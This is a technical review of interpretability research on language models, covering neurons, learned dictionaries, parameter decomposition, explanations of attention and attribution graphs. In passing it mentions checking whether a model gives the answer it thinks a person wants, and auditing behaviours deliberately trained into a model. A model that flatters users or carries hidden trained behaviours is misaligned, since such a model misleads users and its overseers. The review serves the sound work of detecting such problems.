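Comparing independently trained dictionaries does not require a list of concepts. In Choi and colleagues' artificial tests, designs whose training runs agreed more closely also recovered more of the true features, and the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for feature directions. But dictionaries that all favour common concepts could agree and still omit the same rare ones. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each design also favours concepts arranged in a particular way, and that different designs recover different concepts. Comparing different designs should therefore expose more gaps, but not the concepts that every design misses.

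Researchers could also train a model on invented concepts that appear at known frequencies, then count how many a second team finds without being told what to look for. This would give a detection rate for each frequency, but those rates would apply to a model's natural concepts only if the invented ones resemble them.

Some researchers hoped for "enumerative safety", which depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation. Marks doubts that such an account would be much more valuable than an approximate one. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the part that matters, for example when checking whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks a person wants.

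## Can researchers do without learned dictionaries?

Researchers have tried three alternatives to learned dictionaries. The first is to study the model's own neurons, which needs no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error, but a large model can use hundreds of thousands of neurons on each token. The second is to split the model's weights into small parts. This method also covers attention, but the largest published test on a whole language model used one with 67 million parameters. The third is to train a new model that is easier to interpret, but this either takes far more compute or explains only the last step.

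### The argument for neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. A 2023 OpenAI project that used language models to explain neurons could interpret only about 1.7% of them, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, has since changed position. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay, proposes, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons.

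The argument begins with InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several for particular kinds. Their neurons should instead have been the most jumbled if networks packed unrelated concepts together whenever they ran short of neurons.

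Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion in language models to neurons that extend one function to related cases. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair.

To count jobs, Cammarata treats each neuron as two units. In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the token's vector x:

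a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron then adds a · w to the residual stream, where w is its output weights. SiLU stays near zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first reading works as a gate. The activation a can be positive or negative, and these two signs are called the neuron's poles. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

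These percentages depend on the minimum activation that counts. One neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic, but it also activates weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that, in several language models, even the neurons most closely tied to one concept also respond to others. Each concept tended to produce activations within its own range, with little overlap between ranges, so a description of a neuron's strongest activations can be accurate and still leave out what its weaker ones mean.

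### Removing the weak activations

Cammarata's case is therefore much stronger if the model works almost as well without the weak activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. At each layer and token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen by the router and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

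They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a short description of each. Given only that description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the test was easy because it compared passages that activate the neuron with random text. A description that is much too broad would do almost as well as the correct one.

Their other two tests are harder to pass by luck. In one, a model used the description to guess a neuron's activation on each token where the neuron was strongly active. Replacing the real values with these guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. In the other, a model used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

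Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They worked out these roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They agree that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare second role for tornadoes.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026, LessWrong) objects that such results depend on the texts researchers choose. Because safety researchers care most about unusual situations, the post calls for the same tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A 2.9% rise in average loss would be little evidence about these cases, which make up a tiny part of any general corpus.

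### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers can also interpret a neuron by its effect, because it always adds a multiple of the same vector w, whatever made it active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic fellowship project. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a neuron that is active both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect is consistent even though its inputs make it look polysemantic. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

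Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens, which estimates the concepts a direction at a middle layer stands for by averaging its effects on later computation over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of those positions add noise to the average, so the 1% figure also depends on an imperfect tool. Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of these neurons stand for something related to the fact. Someone looking for a rare concept, such as a small village, would probably find a combination of broader neurons rather than one neuron for that village.

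Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons, like dictionary latents, detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model, because further training keeps the same neurons and researchers can compare each one before and after. A dictionary allows this comparison only if it still fits the changed model.

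### Circuits made of neurons

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had already shown in November 2025 that neurons can make compact circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which Llama 3.1 8B should continue with "does" rather than "do". Let m be the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. The researchers scored a candidate circuit C by

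faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is measured on the intact model, m(C) on the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average activation, and m(∅) on the model with everything set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1, and a circuit of SAE latents needed roughly as many units to do so.

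Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse. Researchers usually used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the output weights have mixed the neurons together, and circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also used a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, which needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten.

The researchers then repeated a well-known test in which the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 influential neurons, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer as expected. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

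But a circuit also includes the connections between neurons, and on the verb task the researchers needed about 100,000 of them to get above 80% faithfulness. They write that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their method also freezes the attention weights, as attribution graphs built from transcoders do.

### The count rises with model size

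Two hundred neurons are enough to determine a model's choice between two verbs, but keeping all of its predictions nearly intact takes far more. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) used the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were MoE models and 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLP block in each layer.

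In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
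| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The families cover different ranges of model size, which exaggerates the contrast between them. Each time the number of parameters doubled, the count rose by about 58% in Gemma 3 and 18% in Granite. The count grew in every family, but more slowly than the number of parameters.

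The group also thinks the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is too favourable, because Tigges and colleagues removed neurons only from the experts the router chooses and not from the always-on shared expert. When the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all active neurons are ranked together, the model needs about 12% of them to stay within the same budget. At that rate, a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 1.07 million neurons active per token in its MoE layers, would need about 130,000.

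The group's last criticism is about how selective the expert neurons look. Tigges and colleagues measured each neuron only on the tokens that the router sends to its expert. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective in two MoE models. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting, and a full explanation of a neuron must also explain the router's choice. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that expert neurons are less polysemantic than dense ones, which sorting may partly explain. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not carry over.

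Describing a model's computation takes fewer dictionary latents than neurons, but the latents introduce error. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku uses about 235 latents on each token and leaves a fifth of the MLP output unexplained. The largest Gemma 3 model needs over a thousand times as many neurons to keep the rise in loss small. Ignoring weak neurons also introduces error, but researchers can inspect it because every discarded activation belongs to a known neuron.

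Using neurons also takes much less compute. They need no additional training, and DeepSeek-V3's 30.5 million expert neurons have 61 million poles to label, compared with nearly a billion latents in a set of 16-million-latent dictionaries. The saving would shrink if an agent had to run experiments for each label.

### Splitting the weights

Dictionaries and neurons describe a model's activations, while parameter decomposition splits its weights into parts, assuming that the model uses only a few of them on any one token. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), that version stored a full copy of the parameter list for each component, and a successor made the method more practical by using much smaller components. Researchers had applied the successor to toy models and to a single layer of GPT-2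 small before Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each part of the matrix, called a subcomponent, measures how far an input points along one direction v and writes that amount along another direction u. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can overlap as features in superposition do.

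A second network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is for every token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by some number between its g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with g = 1 is therefore never changed, while one with g = 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. Training also rewards low values of g, so that few subcomponents count as important.

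If training only ever switched off all the unimportant parts together, it could produce a separate part for each text in the training data. Each part would reproduce the right output for its text but reveal nothing about the model. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues set the unimportant parts to random strengths and also search for the combination of strengths that damages the output most. A part made for one text would then be switched on for other texts and make their outputs wrong.

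The model had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were important on each token. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the original model's training curve to convert each loss into training compute.

| What stays switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
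| Important ones fully, the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The best-known comparison is GPT-4, where inserting a sparse autoencoder at one place in the network raised the loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. Here the researchers replaced the weights of every layer and did about as well, though on a model thousands of times smaller. A 2.9% rise in loss, as in the neuron results, would bring this model's loss to about 2.79, between the table's rows for 82% and 27% of the compute.

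Bigger dictionaries split one feature among many latents, and this method appears to avoid that. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the comparison transcoders used nearly all their latents. The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, once the researchers ignored subcomponents with importance below 0.1. They also gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the transcoders had the same training objective.

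Parameter decomposition applies to attention without modification, since the queries, keys, values and outputs all come from weight matrices. Most of the attention subcomponents span several heads. One pair, for example, makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Neurons don't explain attention, and researchers have had trouble explaining it with dictionaries. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam predicts that researchers will use parameter decomposition for attention, the fairly sparse MLP blocks as they are, and another tool for the residual stream.

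The method's weak point is robustness. A search for damaging combinations of parts that the method marks as unimportant raised the KL divergence from the original model's output to 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320, so some of those parts matter a great deal in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can exploit random interference between unused parts, but they have no firm answer on how much robustness is enough.

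The researchers' attempt to edit the model also only partly succeeded. They altered one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with "o". A conventional fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. When trained on only ten examples, that method disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. The researchers had picked emoticons because few subcomponents seemed to deal with them.

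Parameter decomposition removes the mismatch between a dictionary and the network it approximates, since any combination of the parts is a valid setting of the original weights. But it is still computationally demanding. Judging by the matrix sizes, the 38,912 available subcomponents contain between 60 and 150 million numbers, two to five times as many as the 28 million parameters they describe, not counting the network that predicts their importance. Bushnaq and colleagues want better search methods and a better importance network before they move to larger models.

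### Training models to be readable

Developers could also train models to be interpretable. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

The researchers gave these models small tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and removed the parts of the model each task didn't need. The remaining circuits were simple enough to follow. In the string-closing circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double from single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models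 with the same loss.

A weight-sparse model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Even at the low end, a weight-sparse counterpart of DeepSeek-V3 would take as much compute to train as a hundred DeepSeek-V3s. Larger sparse models offered a better balance between ability and readability, but researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Studying a sparse model explains only that model unless it is linked to a dense one. Researchers have also trained sparse models to mirror existing dense ones, with preliminary results.

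Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, ask for much less and pay much less. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, has eight billion parameters and writes by filling in masked tokens. Between its transformer layers and its output sits a concept module, which expresses the final vector as a sum of directions. In outline, the logit of a token y is

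logit(y) = Σₖ cₖ (eₖ · W_y) + the unlabelled part

where cₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ its direction and W_y the output weights for y. Every labelled concept's contribution to an output is therefore exact, and users can steer the model by changing cₖ. To supply the labels, Guide Labs built a library of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and annotated more than a trillion tokens of training text with them.

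Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of compute and found a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through them. The module accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would fall below 1% at frontier size. The finished model scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because those models also differ in data and design, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. Results from the smaller models predicted the loss of the eight-billion-parameter model to within 0.11. This is a loose check, because a gap of 0.13 corresponded to nearly three quarters of the training compute in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied.

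The concept module makes the last step readable, but it doesn't explain how the eight-billion-parameter network in front of it, which is still an ordinary transformer, computes each concept's strength. The library is also fixed before training. It has 33,000 entries, about a thousandth as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and a concept that nobody labelled can affect the output only through the unlabelled part.

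## How can the behaviour of attention be explained?

Researchers can use the same dictionaries for attention heads as for MLP blocks to explain what a head copies from earlier tokens, but explaining why the head attends to those tokens is much harder.

### A list and a table

Let Q, K and V be the matrices that turn a token's vector x into its query, key and value. For a given attention weight Aᵢⱼ, the head moves this from token j to token i:

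Aᵢⱼ · WVxⱼ

The expression is linear in xⱼ, so if a dictionary describes xⱼ as a sum of latents, a′₁d₁ + a′₂d₂ + …, each latent contributes its own term. The explanation is then a list with one line per active latent.

The attention weight itself comes from the score qᵢ · kⱼ, which multiplies two activations together, one from each token. Replacing both with their latents gives

score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ a′ₙ (Qdₘ · Kdₙ) + terms for the bias and the reconstruction error

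where aₘ is the value of latent m at the attending token (the query side) and a′ₙ is the value of latent n at the token it attends to (the key side). The explanation is now a table, with a row for every active query latent and a column for every active key latent. A key latent has no fixed effect, because it can raise the score with one query and lower it with another.

Even a complete table does not explain the attention weight, because the softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the others. If a token has a score of 5 and the only other token has a score of 3, the first gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 7 reduces the first token's share to 12%, although nothing in its table has changed.

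### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs freeze attention weights because their arrows add up only if every step between latents is linear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still freezes them, along with the terms that rescale activations between blocks. The resulting graph shows which information moved between tokens, but not why a head attended where it did.

In some prompts, the answer depends entirely on which token the model attends to. Suppose a question asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B", and its attribution graph has a strong arrow from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the output. The graph would look much the same if the model were guessing. The researchers wanted to know how the model came to attend to option B rather than A or C.

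### Tracing the scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this step to attribution graphs and tried it on Haiku. The method has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, and build a graph with arrows only between latents in neighbouring layers.
2. For each arrow between two tokens, calculate how much of it each head carries. This is the head's loading.
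3. For the heads with the largest loadings, expand the score into pairs of latents and sort the pairs by size.
4. Change a latent's value only inside those heads' queries or keys, and check whether the attention and the output change as the table predicts.

If the arrow runs from latent s to latent t, the loading of head h is

a_s a_t · (d_t · W_h V_h d_s) · A_h(t, s)

The first step is there because ordinary graphs connect latents many layers apart, and influence can take many routes through the heads in between. With 128 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are 129⁵, or about 36 billion, routes through five layers. Stopping at every layer leaves at most 128 heads per arrow. However, influence through the MLP blocks is then no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from. Kamath and colleagues also tried dictionaries for the attention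 blocks alone, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

On the multiple-choice prompt, a few heads accounted for the edge in the attribution graph. Their attention scores came largely from "correct answer" latents on the key side, which interacted with the query's bias term and with latents active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly in multiple-choice contexts. Steering the "correct answer" latents on the tokens of different options supported this account. It is incomplete because error nodes hid how the model identified 1945 as correct.

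Another prompt asked whether a banana is yellow, and a second version asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question, as they had expected. In both versions, information flowed from "banana" to the colour word, and the latents involved did not explain why the answers differed. The difference was in which attention heads attended to "banana". One group does so when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Suppressing a "yellow" latent and adding a "red" one on the query side flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

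The interventions also showed that attention is redundant. Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally" if an Aunt Sally appeared earlier. To stop this, the researchers had to remove the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending to "Sally", since freezing the other heads' attention more than halved the number of heads that had to be changed.

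Kamath and colleagues list competition between tokens as a limitation of their method. It gives the scores for every token, including the negative contributions, but a person has to find the ones that mattered. They also ignored the effect of position, which must matter if a text mentions several aunts.

### How many pairs there are

With 100 active latents on each side, one head has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of latents for a single pair of tokens. Across DeepSeek-V3's 7,808 heads, that is about 78 million. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 pairs of tokens, counting each token's attention to itself, so all the tables together have about 39 trillion entries. Calculating each table takes little compute, and most entries are presumably close to zero. Loadings reduce the work further, but if 3% to 10% of DeepSeek-V3's heads mattered for one pair of tokens, the tables for that pair would still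 have between 2 and 8 million entries.

One shortcut is to add up each row and column, which turns 10,000 entries into 200. This can hide the matching that the table is supposed to explain. Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" after an earlier mention of Aunt Mary Sue, and Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches behind this. With invented numbers, the table looks like this:

| Query latent | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle | Total |
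|---|---|---|---|
| Current token is "Mary" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 7 |

A head with 2, 2, 2 and 1 in the four cells would have the same totals, but it would match "Mary" equally well with any aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues add that even describing this prompt in terms of two matches is a drastic simplification.

Researchers can also compute the table from the weights alone, without a prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates the score between every pair of latents in a dictionary for each head, then applies a softmax to simulate how a query latent would divide its attention among all the others. This identifies latents that attend mostly to a few keys and latents that attract many queries. The method has to score 268 million pairs per head for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. It also simulates competition between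 individual latents, whereas in a real text the competition is between tokens that each hold many latents.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the joint space of queries and keys into a few low-dimensional, interpretable parts instead of using latents, and then attribute attention scores to those parts. In language models, they found parts for categories of meaning and for binding, which is keeping track of what belongs with what. The resulting table is much smaller, but it covers only the parts that researchers have identified.

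### One head, several behaviours

All of these methods explain one head at a time, but a head may not be a natural unit. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (May 2026) presented a tool for viewing a head's behaviour over a large sample of text. They used it on a head in Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring line width, and found that the head did three unrelated things. It attended from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front of them.

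The third behaviour shows that explanations of single prompts can make a rule look broader than it is. For any one year, the main pair of latents was "current token is 1" and the three-digit ending, which suggests a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried every year, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the tables had shown this cut-off.

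The multiple-choice head is not limited to multiple-choice questions, and none of the examples where it was most active contained one. It seems to help the model repeat something that the text has marked as relevant. A third head attended from a country to the one foreign city in a list in 98% of 185 test sentences, but in ordinary text the researchers often could not tell whether it was doing this.

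### Dictionaries for attention

To separate such behaviours, researchers have adapted the dictionary approach to attention blocks in several ways. The simplest is to train an SAE on the block's output, which gives interpretable latents for the heads' output but takes the attention patterns as given. Multi-token transcoders also read the source tokens, and each of their latents uses its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Those patterns still come from the original model, so they remain unexplained.

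Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, also learns new attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention block with thousands of small heads that each read one direction and write one direction. The heads are trained to reproduce the block's output with only a few active on each token.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active per token |
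|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

Descriptions written by a language model predicted the behaviour of Lorsa heads about as well as they did for SAE latents. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three and tied in the rest. Lorsa heads can also be very specific. When Llama computes 36 + 62, one head responds to first numbers between 27 and 43, another to first numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only first number that fits all three.

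The part of a Lorsa head that copies information is simple, but the part that chooses which tokens to attend to is not. Scores became much worse when He and colleagues gave Lorsa heads smaller queries and keys than the original heads have, so they kept the full size and made groups of 64 or 128 heads share one set to save parameters. Heads in one group therefore attend to the same tokens, so it is doubtful that each can be understood alone. Using the original model's query and key matrices instead of learning new ones raised the unexplained variance from 11.3% to 12.4%. The learned attention patterns thus fit better than the model's own, but they may not be the ones the model uses. Most of the Lorsa heads never became active. Each has about four parameters per dimension of the residual stream, so a thousand Lorsa heads per original head in DeepSeek-V3 would need about 224 billion parameters,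 a third of the model's size.

In the later conference version, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report heads that match characters inside tokens, and they break a toy transformer entirely into sparse parts. The furthest step so far on a real language model is a release from He and Wang's team, described in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). The release generates attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, using transcoders for the MLP blocks and Lorsa heads for attention, and lists the main pairs of latents behind each Lorsa head's attention.

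Researchers disagree about whether a single behaviour is ever spread over several attention heads, which they call attention superposition. He and colleagues traced each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M back to the original heads and found that about half drew on two or more, though the paper's main text gives the figure as a quarter. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. They want a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. The Lorsa example of copying "you" does not meet this standard, because both of the original heads that share it are recognisable induction heads.

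Luger and colleagues also doubt that the right units are simple. Copying a repeated word is arguably one behaviour, but a unit that writes in only one direction can't copy every word, so Lorsa has separate heads for copying last names, abbreviations and Italian text. If the right units have many-dimensional queries and keys, even a perfect decomposition would produce parts that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

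### Making attention sparse

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) continues training an existing model until it uses very little attention, instead of trying to explain dense attention. Every link between two tokens gets a gate that is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1. A closed gate transmits nothing, which softmax can't achieve because its weights never quite reach zero. Training minimises the number of open gates while holding the loss at a chosen target.

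| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Links left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

At the sparsity reported for GPT-2, each head has fewer than ten links in a 64-token text. Copying a letter sequence took 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. Across the tasks tested, accounting for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links in the sparse version than in the original.

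The sparse GPT-2 also made attribution graphs easier to explain. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Working out the heads behind one graph took several minutes instead of several hours. The researchers made these graphs only for GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo was too expensive.

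The loss rose by 0.02 and 0.04, which may not be negligible, since a rise of 0.01 was equivalent to 18% of the training compute in the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The explanations apply to the retrained model, so a developer would have to deploy that version to benefit from them. OLMo's training texts were only 512 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about the attention over very long texts that frontier models depend on.

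### Attention in current models

Kamath and colleagues describe their method for textbook attention and expect it to extend to all the common designs they know of. Some extensions look easy. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so each distance between tokens has its own table. Qwen3 and OLMo 2 also normalise the queries and keys, according to *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of technical reports on open-weight models. The score is then no longer a plain product, but researchers could freeze the scaling factors as they do elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3's latent attention computes the keys and values of all heads from one compressed vector per token, so the score is still a product and can be written as a table.

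Sparse attention in some recent models saves computation but doesn't make them much easier to interpret. One common kind, which DeepSeek has used, keeps only the k most relevant earlier tokens for each query. Draye and colleagues point out that a small k removes links the model needs, while a larger one leaves patterns too dense to interpret. An explanation would also have to cover why the model selected those tokens.

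Instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, linear attention and related designs keep a running summary that the model updates as it reads. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention designs, Singh (2026) judges that Mamba and Performer, two of the best-known designs of this kind, are harder to interpret component by component than ordinary attention. In designs where the summary can fade or be overwritten depending on the text, one token's influence on another depends on every token between them, so a table for the two tokens alone can't capture it.

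## How can a computation be traced through many layers?

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they mostly trace how latents at one layer drive latents at later layers. In a deep model these chains get long, and much of their length comes from similar latents repeating across layers. For a prompt asking which country Copenhagen is in, Ameisen and colleagues built a graph with ordinary transcoders that contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents.

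In many models, the norm of the residual stream vector grows exponentially with depth, and each block rescales the vector to a standard size before reading it. Information written by an early layer therefore makes up a shrinking share of what later blocks read, so a model has to keep writing "Copenhagen" if much later layers are to use it.

Long chains are tedious to read, and every extra step is another place where the trail can end in an error node.

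### One dictionary for all the layers

A cross-layer transcoder gives each latent a separate output direction for its own layer and for every later one. In symbols,

a(k) = σ(E(k) x(k))

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(k) is the residual stream entering the MLP block at layer k, E(k) is the encoder, a(k) holds the values of that layer's latents, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the MLP block at layer ℓ. The matrix W(k→ℓ) holds the directions that layer-k latents write at layer ℓ. Layer-1 latents can then replace the seven Copenhagen latents by writing "Copenhagen" wherever the model repeats it.

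Training fits all the layers together. It minimises the squared error summed over the layers, plus a penalty

λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of all of latent i's output directions joined end to end into one vector. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent costs little more than a moderately active one.

### Building and pruning the graph

In an attribution graph, the arrow from latent s to latent t has the weight

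a_s · Σ d_s(ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) e_t

The sum runs over the layers from s up to the layer just before t. The vector d_s(ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the direction t reads, and J(ℓ→t) is the combined effect of the frozen attention heads and the residual stream on a signal passing from layer ℓ to t. The weights of the arrows into a latent add up to its value before the threshold, so the graph accounts for each latent's activity exactly.

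Computing all the arrows into one node takes one backward pass through the model. Ameisen and colleagues report 235 active latents per token for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a 1,000-token prompt would need 235,000 backward passes. For long prompts, researchers instead start at the output, repeatedly compute the arrows into the most influential remaining node, and stop after a fixed number of nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* stops at 7,500 latents.

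Pruning then removes most of what is left. Let A be the table of arrow weights, rescaled as they are for the replacement score. A² gives the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and the total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

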